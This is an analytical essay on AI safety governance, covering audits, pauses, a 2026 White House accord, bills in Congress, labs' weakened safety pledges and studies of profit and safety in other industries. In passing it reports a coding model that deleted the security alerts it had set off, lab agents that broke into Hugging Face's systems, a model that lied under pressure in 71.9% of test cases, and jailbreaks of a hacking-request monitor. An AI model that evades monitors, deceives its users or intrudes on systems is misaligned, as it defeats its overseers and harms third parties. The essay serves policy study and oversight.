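An audit requirement is stricter than a duty to publish because an outsider checks whether the lab has done what it claims. The audit may take place once before release, or evaluators may work inside the lab all year. Either way, its effect depends on what happens when a lab fails. *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits* proposes external standards, independent audits, the authority to block a release, and mandatory incident reporting after release.

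Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that outside testers can find faults but can't change a company's behaviour on their own. She wanted a duty to fix those faults and a clear division of responsibility, and said outside assessment had fallen short in finance and aviation. A lab that chooses and pays its auditor can also look for a lenient one.

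The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed licensed private regulators in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set a required outcome, such as a maximum rate for a given type of failure, and license private firms whose methods could achieve it. Every AI company would have to hire one of these firms and obey its rules. The firms would compete to find cheaper and better methods, while the government would check their results and withdraw the licences of any that fell short.

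This would let specialists update the technical rules without waiting for a legislature. But labs would be the regulators' customers, so a regulator could win business by being lenient, and only the government's checks would prevent that. Those checks work well when failures are common enough to count. A government can compare how often two regulators' clients leak data, but catastrophes such as pandemics are too rare to compare this way. It would have to rely on indirect measures, such as how often a lab's monitors catch planted sabotage, and labs could learn to do well on those without becoming much safer.

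Parts of this approach have entered political debate. In *AI policy window*, OpenAI announced its support for two California bills, SB 813 on infrastructure for independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. By September, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were discussing a body to test advanced models before release, according to a CNN report that Rubio-Licht cites.

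### Slowing down and stopping

Audits make developers prove they are careful but don't directly limit how fast AI improves. In July 2026, the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which Jasmine Wang signed, asked the US government to limit that pace. Because the letter was addressed to the government, lab employees could sign it without asking their own employer to slow down alone.

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, also made most of the slowdown depend on others. He proposed that labs admit outside evaluators with "employee-like access", that the industry then coordinate its pace, and that countries then cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did, but it can't take the other two alone. An agreement between competitors to slow down might break antitrust law unless the government approved it. The labs would also have to decide what to slow, since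 a limit on computing power would do little about progress that comes from AI systems improving their own training methods.

The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that the group Irreplaceable launched a seven-figure campaign in December, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, to halt all frontier AI development. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, argues that a pause would give a slow Congress time to write good laws.

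Christiano thought that a long, worldwide and well-enforced pause, which also covered production of some kinds of computing hardware, would reduce the risk more than any framework. He was much less sure about a pause by Western labs alone, because some work would move to countries with laxer rules, and chipmakers would keep producing chips, so developers could catch up very quickly when the pause ended. Critics reply that other technologies offer no clear precedent for such a rapid catch-up.

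Advocates of a treaty against superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability, acknowledge that it would delay useful technology and end America's lead, and that inspections might expose secrets. They accept these drawbacks because they expect an uncontrolled race to be worse. Someone who thinks the danger is modest, or that safety research advances mainly by studying stronger models, would reasonably prefer audits.

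### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four layers of protection. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure they don't hack other systems. An internal team should check that the controls work, and an external auditor should check again. An independent board committee should oversee both and see that problems are fixed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method.

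These measures are sensible, and covering training improves on policies that focus on release. The dispute is about whether the companies have to carry them out. Zachary Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* is by a former official of the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States for security risks. By law, the terms of that committee's agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. The accord's main sentence, by contrast, reads "we believe each company should implement" the four layers, a statement that the former official argues nobody can prove false. The companies wrote "will" only when they promised to meet regularly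 about standards.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, took a more favourable view. It called the accord an innovative way to catch faults before they do harm, and liked that companies could choose auditors without government licensing. It also argued that the accord might be enforceable after all, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could punish companies that break public promises. The text partly supports this, since the signatories also wrote that "each of our companies are committed to doing this".

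Still, the FTC would need a promise specific enough for a company to break. A lab with no external auditor would be an easy case, but one with poor monitoring could insist that its controls were "robust", and Cato asks who would decide. Cato also points out that the accord doesn't bind a new lab that never signed it, and doesn't say what sanctions the government may use, which leaves the executive free to punish companies with little justification. Even on its most favourable reading, the accord doesn't solve the collective action problem, because it covers only today's leading companies, and they could all sign and then do the minimum.

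AI companies had made voluntary promises before. In the Biden White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), they promised safety testing and other measures, intended to last until regulations covered the same issues. Three years later, Congress had not passed such rules for frontier models. The 2026 signatories wrote only that "it may make sense" to turn their steps into law over time.

### Bills in Congress

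Any federal rules will have to come from the Congress that meets in January 2027. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. As of 4 December, the Associated Press found no clear consensus on which ideas could become law. Trump objects to anything that might hold the industry back, so a strict bill would probably need dozens of Republican votes to override a veto, which takes 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate.

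The bill with the most bipartisan support is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July. It would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a frontier model's development, release or internal use if this "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". That power would cover tests like the one behind the Hugging Face break-in, but an official might not have judged the danger imminent or catastrophic until the agents were already loose, if at all.

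The main dispute over the bill is about preemption, the power of federal law to override state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the July version would have stopped states from adding new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan outlined a rewrite that would let stronger state laws stand and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones. According to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite, Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

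Other proposals would restrict development itself. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until a federal agency existed to protect the public. Their definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research, to break into secured systems and to keep running when a human tries to shut it down. Existing models already do the first two to some extent. If meeting one criterion were enough, the ban could cover products already on sale. If a model had to meet every criterion, the ban might exclude a very dangerous model that did not resist being shut down. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require much less. Companies would have to remain able to shut down their systems, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so after certain catastrophic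 incidents.

### Who would write the rules

Critics worry about regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Large labs can afford lawyers, auditors and security teams, so costly rules may protect them from new competitors. They also have better access to officials. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House discussed rules for frontier AI with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others in August 2026, which annoyed smaller labs. Amba Kak, who favours regulation, argues that AI companies can no longer oppose every rule and so have decided to put themselves "in the driver's seat", as quoted in the AI Now Institute's *AI giants go on charm offensive to avert public backlash*.

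Some people suspect that warnings of catastrophe are a pretext for shutting out competitors. The Center for AI Policy's *OpenAI Safety Team's Departure is a Fire Alarm* replied that this can't explain why OpenAI's safety researchers gave up large salaries and risked their shares to leave. That is a good argument that the researchers were sincere, but sincere people can still support rules that happen to benefit large companies.

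High thresholds answer part of the objection. A start-up that builds an app on someone else's model will use far fewer than 10²⁶ training operations, so the FRONTIER Act would not cover it. A well-funded new lab trying to catch up with OpenAI would bear the full cost of compliance, though it could also do as much damage as OpenAI. Regulatory capture is a bigger concern when companies decide what counts as safe. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal framework, *A blueprint for a federal framework*, which would turn recent and pending state laws into national ones. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, pointed out that the proposal arrived just as Washington was looking for an approach. OpenAI has also backed the FRONTIER Act. The Act would now let stronger state laws survive, so whether OpenAI continues to back it will be a fair test of how much regulation the company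 wants.

### Rules that age

AI changes so quickly that any detailed standard may soon be useless. For example, if better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need only about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. A dangerous model could then fall well below a legal threshold based on computing power.

Legislators can reduce this problem by writing lasting duties into law and leaving the details to an agency or licensed regulators. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Peter Wildeford sees voluntary standards as a useful step toward such laws, since companies can find out what works before lawmakers require it. But this process takes time, and in aviation it took decades.

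States can also experiment. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a December panel at which the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia objected to a proposed three-year limit on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, replied that conflicting state laws burden companies, especially small ones. Trahan's rewrite is closer to Fiefia's position, because it sets a national minimum and lets states respond to dangers that Congress didn't foresee.

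### Developers out of reach

National rules can't directly control a lab in another country, but they can apply to foreign companies that want local customers, as the EU's do. Open-weight models are harder to control because no regulator can recall the copies once the weights are public. A law can require domestic developers to test a model before publishing its weights, but it can't require this of foreign developers.

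Governments therefore face the same problem as the two labs. An article in Lawfare warns that states may loosen their laws to attract money and talent, although all of them would suffer if lax regulation led to a global catastrophe. There is no world government to fine them, so they need either a treaty or something valuable to withhold from one another.

Advanced chips are the most obvious candidate, because only a few companies can make them and the United States controls many of the exports. But the United States has used this power inconsistently. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although none had yet shipped. Chinese developers could also rent restricted chips in overseas data centres, and the department did not address this loophole until November.

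The objection is strongest against a long halt in one country, which would give foreign developers time to overtake it. Audits and incident reports would take a leading lab much less time, so the objection to them is weaker. The companies whose models broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 were American, so American law can bind them whatever developers in other countries do.

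## Have the labs' safety practices weakened?

The arguments for common rules and for the view that commerce erodes safety both rest on the assumption that labs left to themselves become less careful. Whether they have done so depends on which part of their practice we look at. Labs' written promises have broadly become weaker, and labs have not kept them consistently. Labs have mostly expanded the safeguards they use, but their models have also become more dangerous.

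### What the labs promise

The broadest recent comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence. The July edition covers nine companies. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators, such as whether a company lets outsiders test its models before release and how it protects whistleblowers. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged the grades on the US grade-point scale, where an A is worth 4 points, a C 2 and an F 0.

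| Company | Score | Grade, winter 2025 | Grade, summer 2026 | Safety framework | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C | C+ |
| Meta | 1.32 | D | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai (China) | 0.88 | D | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | 0.87 | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | F | D | D- |
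| DeepSeek (China) | 0.47 | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral (France) | 0.33 | Not graded | F | F | F |

Four companies' grades fell and only Meta's rose, but the changes are less informative than they look. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, and one passage of the institute's report still gives it a C+. The institute also added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, so the grades are not fully comparable with those from winter. xAI's score fell partly because of problems outside catastrophic risk. For example, reviewers cited reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of minors.

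More usefully, the institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. OpenAI added its competitor clause in 2025, and Anthropic dropped its pledge in February 2026. One reviewer judged that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had also backslid.

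A weakened pledge may still have some force. When METR compared the policies in December 2025, all four companies still had conditions for halting development. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to halting work on any model that reaches the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. But the same revision narrowed the policy in other ways. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under the framework and moved nuclear weapons and long-range autonomy (a model's ability to carry out a long operation, such as a cyberattack, without human direction) to a list of subjects for further research. Its reasons were mostly technical. For instance, it said that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

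The Index has serious limits as a measure of safety. The institute relies mainly on public information and can't verify what companies claim, so a careful but secretive lab will score badly. Reviewers weighted the indicators as they saw fit. The indicators include answering the institute's survey, which four companies didn't do, and endorsing an October 2025 statement that called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out that several of the reviewers share the institute's worries about advanced AI. One of them, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, an advocacy group whose general counsel has accused OpenAI of breaking its own rules. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises open-weight models, whose users can add their own safeguards.

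The Future of Life Institute says it wants to put reputational pressure on companies, which is a reason to treat its grades with some caution. The finding about pause commitments depends much less on the institute's views, because anyone can compare the old policies with the new ones.

### Three disputed releases

It is harder to find out whether a lab has kept the promises it still makes. The Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks labs' safety policies, has challenged releases by OpenAI, Google and xAI. Gallagher sets out the group's case against all three in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

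OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, which it did because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached that level. For that level, a table in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes the danger in one column and the required safeguards in another. The safeguards column requires protection against a misaligned model for "large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. Only the danger column mentions long-range autonomy.

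OpenAI acknowledged in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that its monitoring of internal use would not have been adequate for a formal report on those protections, because the monitors reviewed the model's actions only afterwards. But OpenAI argued that it did not need such a report. It said it had "recently realized" that the table was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require the protections only when a model also had long-range autonomy, which it believed Codex lacked.

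The wording favours the critics. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI already calls for a report on misalignment safeguards when a model with long-range autonomy reaches High in any category, so on the company's reading the line in the cybersecurity table would add very little. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from before the dispute, also assumed that a cybersecurity rating alone could trigger these safeguards. OpenAI's reading fits the purpose of the rule, since a model that can't act alone for long is less able to sabotage its developer. But a company that finds an ambiguity just before a launch can clarify the rule first.

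OpenAI also admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. The evidence in its system card is mixed. The model solved none of the challenges in one outside test of multi-stage cyberattacks, but a US government team saw it make progress through tens of hours of analysis. In one of OpenAI's own exercises, the model found a key in a log, used it to delete the security alerts it had set off, and then completed the task.

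California's SB 53 requires a lab to follow its published safety framework, so whether a lab does so is now a legal question. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, and that the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the law requires so little.

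After the break-in at Hugging Face in July, Johnston and Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, argued that OpenAI's internal model had met the framework's definition of Critical in cybersecurity (Fortune, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, 2026). If they were right, the promise to halt development applied to a model that OpenAI was already using.

The case against Google is weaker. On 12 February 2026, Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model spends longer on hard problems. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that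 the existing evaluations therefore applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had run more safety evaluations and was satisfied with the results.

Gemini 3.1 Pro followed a week later, and Google published a separate model card for it (a summary of its tests and limitations). The Midas Project inferred that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along. If so, Google had pointed to tests of the wrong model. According to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google corrected its first statement. The company maintained that the update did not trigger the framework's requirements, but said it had done further safety testing and would share the results.

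Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* doesn't show whether the lab's safety practices have weakened, because it describes tests of reasoning, mathematics, code, physics and chemistry, which measure capability rather than danger. The increase in the reasoning score looks material, though part of it comes from running the model for longer on each problem. If Google ran the safety tests before the launch, it may have done what its framework required and failed only to share the results, but outsiders can't tell whether it ran them.

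xAI's breach is the clearest. On 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) made it a condition of release that a model's dishonesty rate stay below 1 in 2 on a test called MASK. The test asks a model a neutral question to find out what it believes, then puts it under pressure to lie and checks whether it contradicts itself. Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) gave a rate of 71.9% for a model the company was releasing.

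xAI explained that it had built the model for coding and didn't expect people to use it widely as a general assistant, so the result raised no serious concern. It also thought the model posed little risk because it knew less about weapons and hacking than the larger Grok 4. But xAI had attached no exception for coding models to the limit, and it acknowledged in the model card that people could use this one for general chat. The excuse is also odd on its merits. A coding agent can run commands and change files, so its user has particular reason to want an honest account of what it has done. According to Gallagher, a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, came in just under the limit at 49%.

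The breach is easy to prove because xAI had written down a number. The Future of Life Institute wants every lab to set measurable thresholds, and this case shows both why that would help and why labs might resist. OpenAI could argue about what a sentence meant and Google about what counted as a material increase, but xAI could argue only that its limit didn't matter. (It was also a very lax limit, since a model that lied in 49% of cases would pass.)

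A company can also avoid a breach by promising less. Gallagher writes that shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law, instead of submitting its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy. In the Midas Project's view, this framework defines levels of risk but doesn't tie them to binding safeguards. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the framework, but wouldn't learn whether the company had kept its more ambitious promises.

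### Compliance across the industry

Finding out how often labs break their promises requires checking many companies against the same list, because three disputes chosen by a watchdog aren't a representative sample. Jennifer Wang and colleagues did this in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), which scored sixteen companies on public evidence that they had kept their promises to the Biden administration. OpenAI came first with 83%, but the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

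These scores measure what companies disclose as much as what they do. A lab might have excellent security and keep quiet about it to avoid helping thieves. So the low average means that the public usually couldn't tell whether companies had kept their promises, but it doesn't prove that they broke them.

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are easier to check, because the signatories agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. By METR's count, twelve of the twenty signatories had done so by December 2025, ten months after the deadline, and some of the twelve were late. xAI published a draft in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders, and a fuller version six months later. The Future of Life Institute found that neither Mistral nor Z.ai, both signatories, had published a framework by June 2026.

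Compliance with the Seoul promise has therefore improved, even as some of the leading labs have weakened what their frameworks require. A count of the frameworks would not show this weakening.

### Testing and safeguards in use

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers only days to examine new models, down from months. A person who had tested GPT-4, released in 2023, told the newspaper that testers found some dangerous abilities only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient.

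The framework OpenAI published the same month is consistent with both accounts. OpenAI wrote that it could now release better models more often, and so needed evaluations suited to "a faster cadence". It would run automated tests on every model within the framework's scope, and follow them with slower investigations, such as laboratory studies or long expert examinations, only when its safety advisers asked for them.

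Automation can shorten a test without weakening it. If software can put a thousand questions to a model in an afternoon, a lab doesn't need to spend a month on them. But someone has to think of the questions first, and experts who probe a model for weeks may find dangers that nobody had thought to look for. Shorter testing therefore hurts a lab's ability to detect new kinds of danger more than familiar ones.

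Safety practices also show clear signs of growth. OpenAI gave access to GPT-5.3-Codex to the security company Irregular, Apollo Research, and government institutes in the United States and Britain. Hired testers also spent 3,526 hours attacking a single safeguard, a monitor that blocks dangerous requests for help with hacking. In the first part, which took 1,375 hours, they found six universal jailbreaks, methods that worked on every request in a set of forbidden ones. In the second part, they found 132 cases that the monitor wrongly allowed.

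The UK's AI Security Institute found a jailbreak of its own in about ten hours. It worked on roughly 78% of requests when given up to 200 attempts at each. OpenAI released the model anyway, reasoning that jailbreaks would be hard to find, that its other monitoring would catch many of the people who used them, and that it could fix flaws as they appeared. The decision may have been reasonable, but it shows why hours of testing are a poor measure of safety. Thorough tests found serious flaws, and OpenAI launched the model before it had fixed them all.

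Other labs test more widely too. For the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta tested a coding model for the catastrophic risks in its framework and for signs of misalignment. It released the weights because it found no risks beyond those "present in the current AI ecosystem". Marginal-risk arguments like this can let danger build up over many releases. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes outside testing focused on catastrophic risk, though the testers had an early version of the model. Google DeepMind has extended its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and internal deployment, according to the Future of Life Institute.

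The institute's reviewers still found large gaps. None of the nine companies had run trials to measure how much its latest flagship model helps people do harm. Almost none obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests, and some paid the outsiders who examined their models. Only OpenAI disclosed how outside testing related to internal use, and it said that some of that testing was not finished until after a period of broad use by its own staff. Testing should come before internal use for risks like the Hugging Face break-in, which began inside a lab.

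OpenAI's monitoring has improved since February, when the company could review what internal Codex models had done only after the event. Its monitors on Astra can now prompt the security team to interrupt dangerous activity, though automatic shutdown has failed at least once.

The risk from a lab's models can grow even as its safeguards improve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monitor catches 90% of dangerous actions and a model attempts 100 in a year, so the monitor misses 10. If the lab raises the catch rate to 95% but gives later models so much more work that they attempt 500 a year, the monitor misses 25. The lab could then truthfully say that its safeguards were the best it had ever had, even though its critics were right that the danger had grown.

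### Whether commerce is the cause

Some evidence suggests that competition is a cause, including OpenAI's competitor clause. Gallagher quotes Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, who told Time that the company couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". She also notes that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate promises that reduced their returns. Their explanation deserves more weight because they gave it in advance.

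Still, fear of rivals is not quite the same as a desire for profit, since a nonprofit lab might also drop a pause commitment if it thought a careless competitor would otherwise win.

Labs made some of the changes because they learned more. They found that capability tests often give unclear results, and they updated their frameworks to include dangers the first versions missed. But if learning were the main cause, we would expect some labs to have made stricter commitments to stop. The leading labs have mostly added tests, reports and new subjects, while weakening the promises that could prevent a launch. That pattern is consistent with commercial pressure, but also with Karnofsky's view that a pause by one lab does little good.

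Politics has pushed labs toward both stronger and weaker safety commitments. The Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. xAI (2025) wrote its December framework to comply with California's law. But a law that makes promises binding gives companies a reason to promise less, as Anthropic's separate compliance document suggests. In March 2026, the White House recommended overriding state AI laws without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks, which gave labs less reason to expect strict rules.

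Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have some of the most successful AI businesses in the world, and they received the highest grades in the Index, so the ranking doesn't support the simple view that more business means less safety. Rich companies can afford more testing and more people to document it. xAI and Mistral did much worse, as the race model would predict for teams that are trying to catch up. The ranking covers only nine companies in very different countries, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. Anthropic has also given up revenue on principle. According to the institute, it lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, citing autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

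The strongest evidence that labs weakened their safety practices for commercial reasons is still the OpenAI executives' emails about hurrying tests to meet release dates, but these concern only one company and one set of decisions. OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 show that its managers don't always put speed first.

Better data could settle much of this. For every launch, a lab could record when the final version of the model was ready, when testers received it, which tests they skipped or cut short, and the planned and actual release dates. It could also record each time executives overruled their safety advisers, as OpenAI's framework allows. An outside researcher could then compare launches that closely followed a rival's release with other launches. If testers usually had 20 days but only 8 when a rival had just released a model, competition would be the likely cause. If testing time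 fell by the same amount for every launch, automation would be a better explanation, especially if testers still caught as many deliberately planted faults as before.

OpenAI's system card for Codex reports how many hours testers spent attacking its monitor, but they worked with earlier models, in December and January. It doesn't report how many days anyone had with the final version, or whether the launch date was already fixed.

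## What other hazardous industries show about profit and safety

Other hazardous industries have much better safety data than AI labs do. Airlines, factories, nursing homes and nuclear plants have reported accidents, injuries or deaths for decades, so economists can check whether safety suffers when money is short or owners want higher profits. Most of the studies below find that it does, usually modestly. The main exception is nuclear power, where a fault can be very expensive for the owner and the regulator can shut a plant down.

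### Airlines and factories short of money

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, compared the accident records of 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986 with their operating margins a year earlier. An operating margin is the share of revenue left after running costs, before interest and tax. An event counted as an accident if it killed or seriously injured someone or substantially damaged the aircraft. Rose allowed for flight length, each airline's experience, foreign and Alaskan flying, and general improvement in safety over time.

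In Rose's data, an airline with a margin 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference, had about 7.4% fewer accidents. At early-1980s rates, that means 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The effect became larger when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years, which counts against the explanation that good managers simply produce both profits and safety.

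The main weakness is that accidents are rare. Rose's data contain nearly a thousand of them, yet her main estimate narrowly misses the usual standard for ruling out chance. The effect seemed strongest among smaller airlines, with no clear effect among the largest. This may be because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates air safety, supervises large airlines more tightly, or because large airlines can raise money more easily. Rose also found no rise in accident risk after 1978, when the government let airlines compete more freely, so competition alone did not make flying more dangerous.

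Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, found a similar pattern when they matched injury records from individual US workplaces between 2002 and 2009 with the accounts of the companies that owned them. When a company's ratio of debt to assets rose by one standard deviation (a typical difference between companies), injuries the next year were 5.6% higher, and injuries that made the employee miss at least a day of work were 6.5% higher.

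However, debt may not be what causes the injuries, because companies with heavy machinery may both borrow more and have more injuries. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore studied three events that changed how much cash some companies had, for reasons mostly unrelated to safety.

| Event | Workplaces affected | Estimated effect on injuries | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday on foreign profits, 2004 | Those of companies with profits abroad | 8.7% fewer with more cash | The cash gain is an estimate |
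| Financial crisis, 2008 | Those of companies with large debts due within a year | 11.9% more with less cash | Injuries were already on a different trend |
| Changes in the oil price, 2002–09 | Non-oil workplaces that oil companies owned | 8.4% fewer with more cash | Only 150 workplaces and 19 companies |

These percentages are for a very large change in yearly cash flow, about 15% of a company's assets. The actual gains and losses were smaller, and in the tax holiday and the financial crisis injuries changed by only 2% to 3%. Cohn and Wardlaw acknowledge that none of the tests assigned money at random. But hidden differences between companies are unlikely to have produced the same pattern in three unrelated events.

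Safety is easy to cut in these industries, as at the AI labs, because its benefits are hard to see. Cohn and Wardlaw give the example of a 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery that killed 15 people. Federal investigators blamed it partly on a decision not to replace a worn valve, which they linked to cost-cutting. Lenders can add to the pressure to cut safety. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that ordinary employees became less safe after companies broke the terms of their loans and creditors gained more control.

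### Nursing homes under private equity

A company may also cut corners because its owners want higher profits, even if it has enough money. Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021), in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, looked for this in US nursing homes that private equity firms had bought. Such firms usually borrow heavily to buy companies and have strong incentives to increase profits quickly.

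The study covered 1,674 homes that changed hands between 2000 and 2017, and 4.2 million short-stay patients. It compared these homes with other for-profit homes, so it tests the effect of a stronger profit incentive, not of profit as such. In a simple comparison, deaths during the stay or the next 90 days rose by about 2% after a purchase. But the new owners took in healthier patients, which would make the harm look smaller than it was.

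To get around this, Gupta and colleagues used patients' tendency to choose a nursing home near where they live. Two similar patients may go to different homes only because one lives closer to a home owned by private equity. By comparing such patients, the researchers found that going to a home owned by private equity raised deaths by 11%. If 150 in every 1,000 patients would otherwise have died, that means 16 or 17 more deaths.

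Staffing is a plausible cause. After a purchase, the nursing assistants who do most of the daily care worked 3% fewer hours per patient. But homes added registered nurses for high-risk patients, and the patients who fared worse were mainly lower-risk.

The main weakness is that buyers chose which homes to buy. Deaths weren't rising in those homes before the purchases, which makes it more likely that the purchases were responsible, but the result may not apply to homes that buyers passed over. It is also hard to separate the effects of the desire for profit from those of debt. Interest payments more than tripled after a purchase, and the quality of care fell most in homes with heavier liabilities.

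Gupta and colleagues note that private equity has had good effects in other industries. Nursing homes are unusual because patients find it hard to judge the quality of care and the government pays about three-quarters of the bill. A home that provides worse care may therefore lose few customers. AI labs have more demanding customers, but those customers can't see most of what a lab does to prevent a catastrophe.

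### Why nuclear plants were different

From the late 1990s, US utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent companies. The government had regulated the utilities' prices, but the new owners sold electricity at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared the reactors that were sold with those that weren't, before and after the sales, and found that safety improved at the sold reactors.

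Fires, serious enforcement actions, workers' exposure to radiation and malfunctions that forced unplanned changes in power all fell, according to a summary by Hausman (2014) for the London School of Economics. The plants also generated more electricity. She thinks both improvements happened because a reactor is cheap to run once built, so an owner who sells at market prices loses a lot of profit whenever it stops. A utility that can pass its costs on to customers has less reason to worry about shutdowns.

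Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reactor produces 24,000 megawatt-hours a day and earns $20 on each after running costs. A 30-day shutdown would cost its owner $14.4 million. If repairing a fault for $1 million reduced the chance of such a shutdown by 10 percentage points, it would save $1.44 million on average, so even an owner who cared only about profit would pay for it. But suppose the fault stops the reactor only if an inspector finds it, and inspectors find half of such faults. The average saving drops to $720,000, which is less than the repair costs, so the same owner would skip it.

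Hausman warns that her result might not hold under weaker regulation. It might also fail at a plant that will soon close, where the owner has few future profits to protect. Limited liability gives any plant owner, like an AI lab, too little reason to prevent a disaster. Her study can't measure the chance of a disaster directly, so she has to assume that plants with fewer small problems are also less likely to have a catastrophic one.

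The improvement itself is in dispute. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Zhen Lei and Chen-Hao Tsai re-examined the evidence on emergency shutdowns. After correcting what they considered problems with the data and methods, they found a much smaller effect, which was not statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman responded in a 2019 comment. Lei and Tsai did not report the decline in safety that policymakers had feared.

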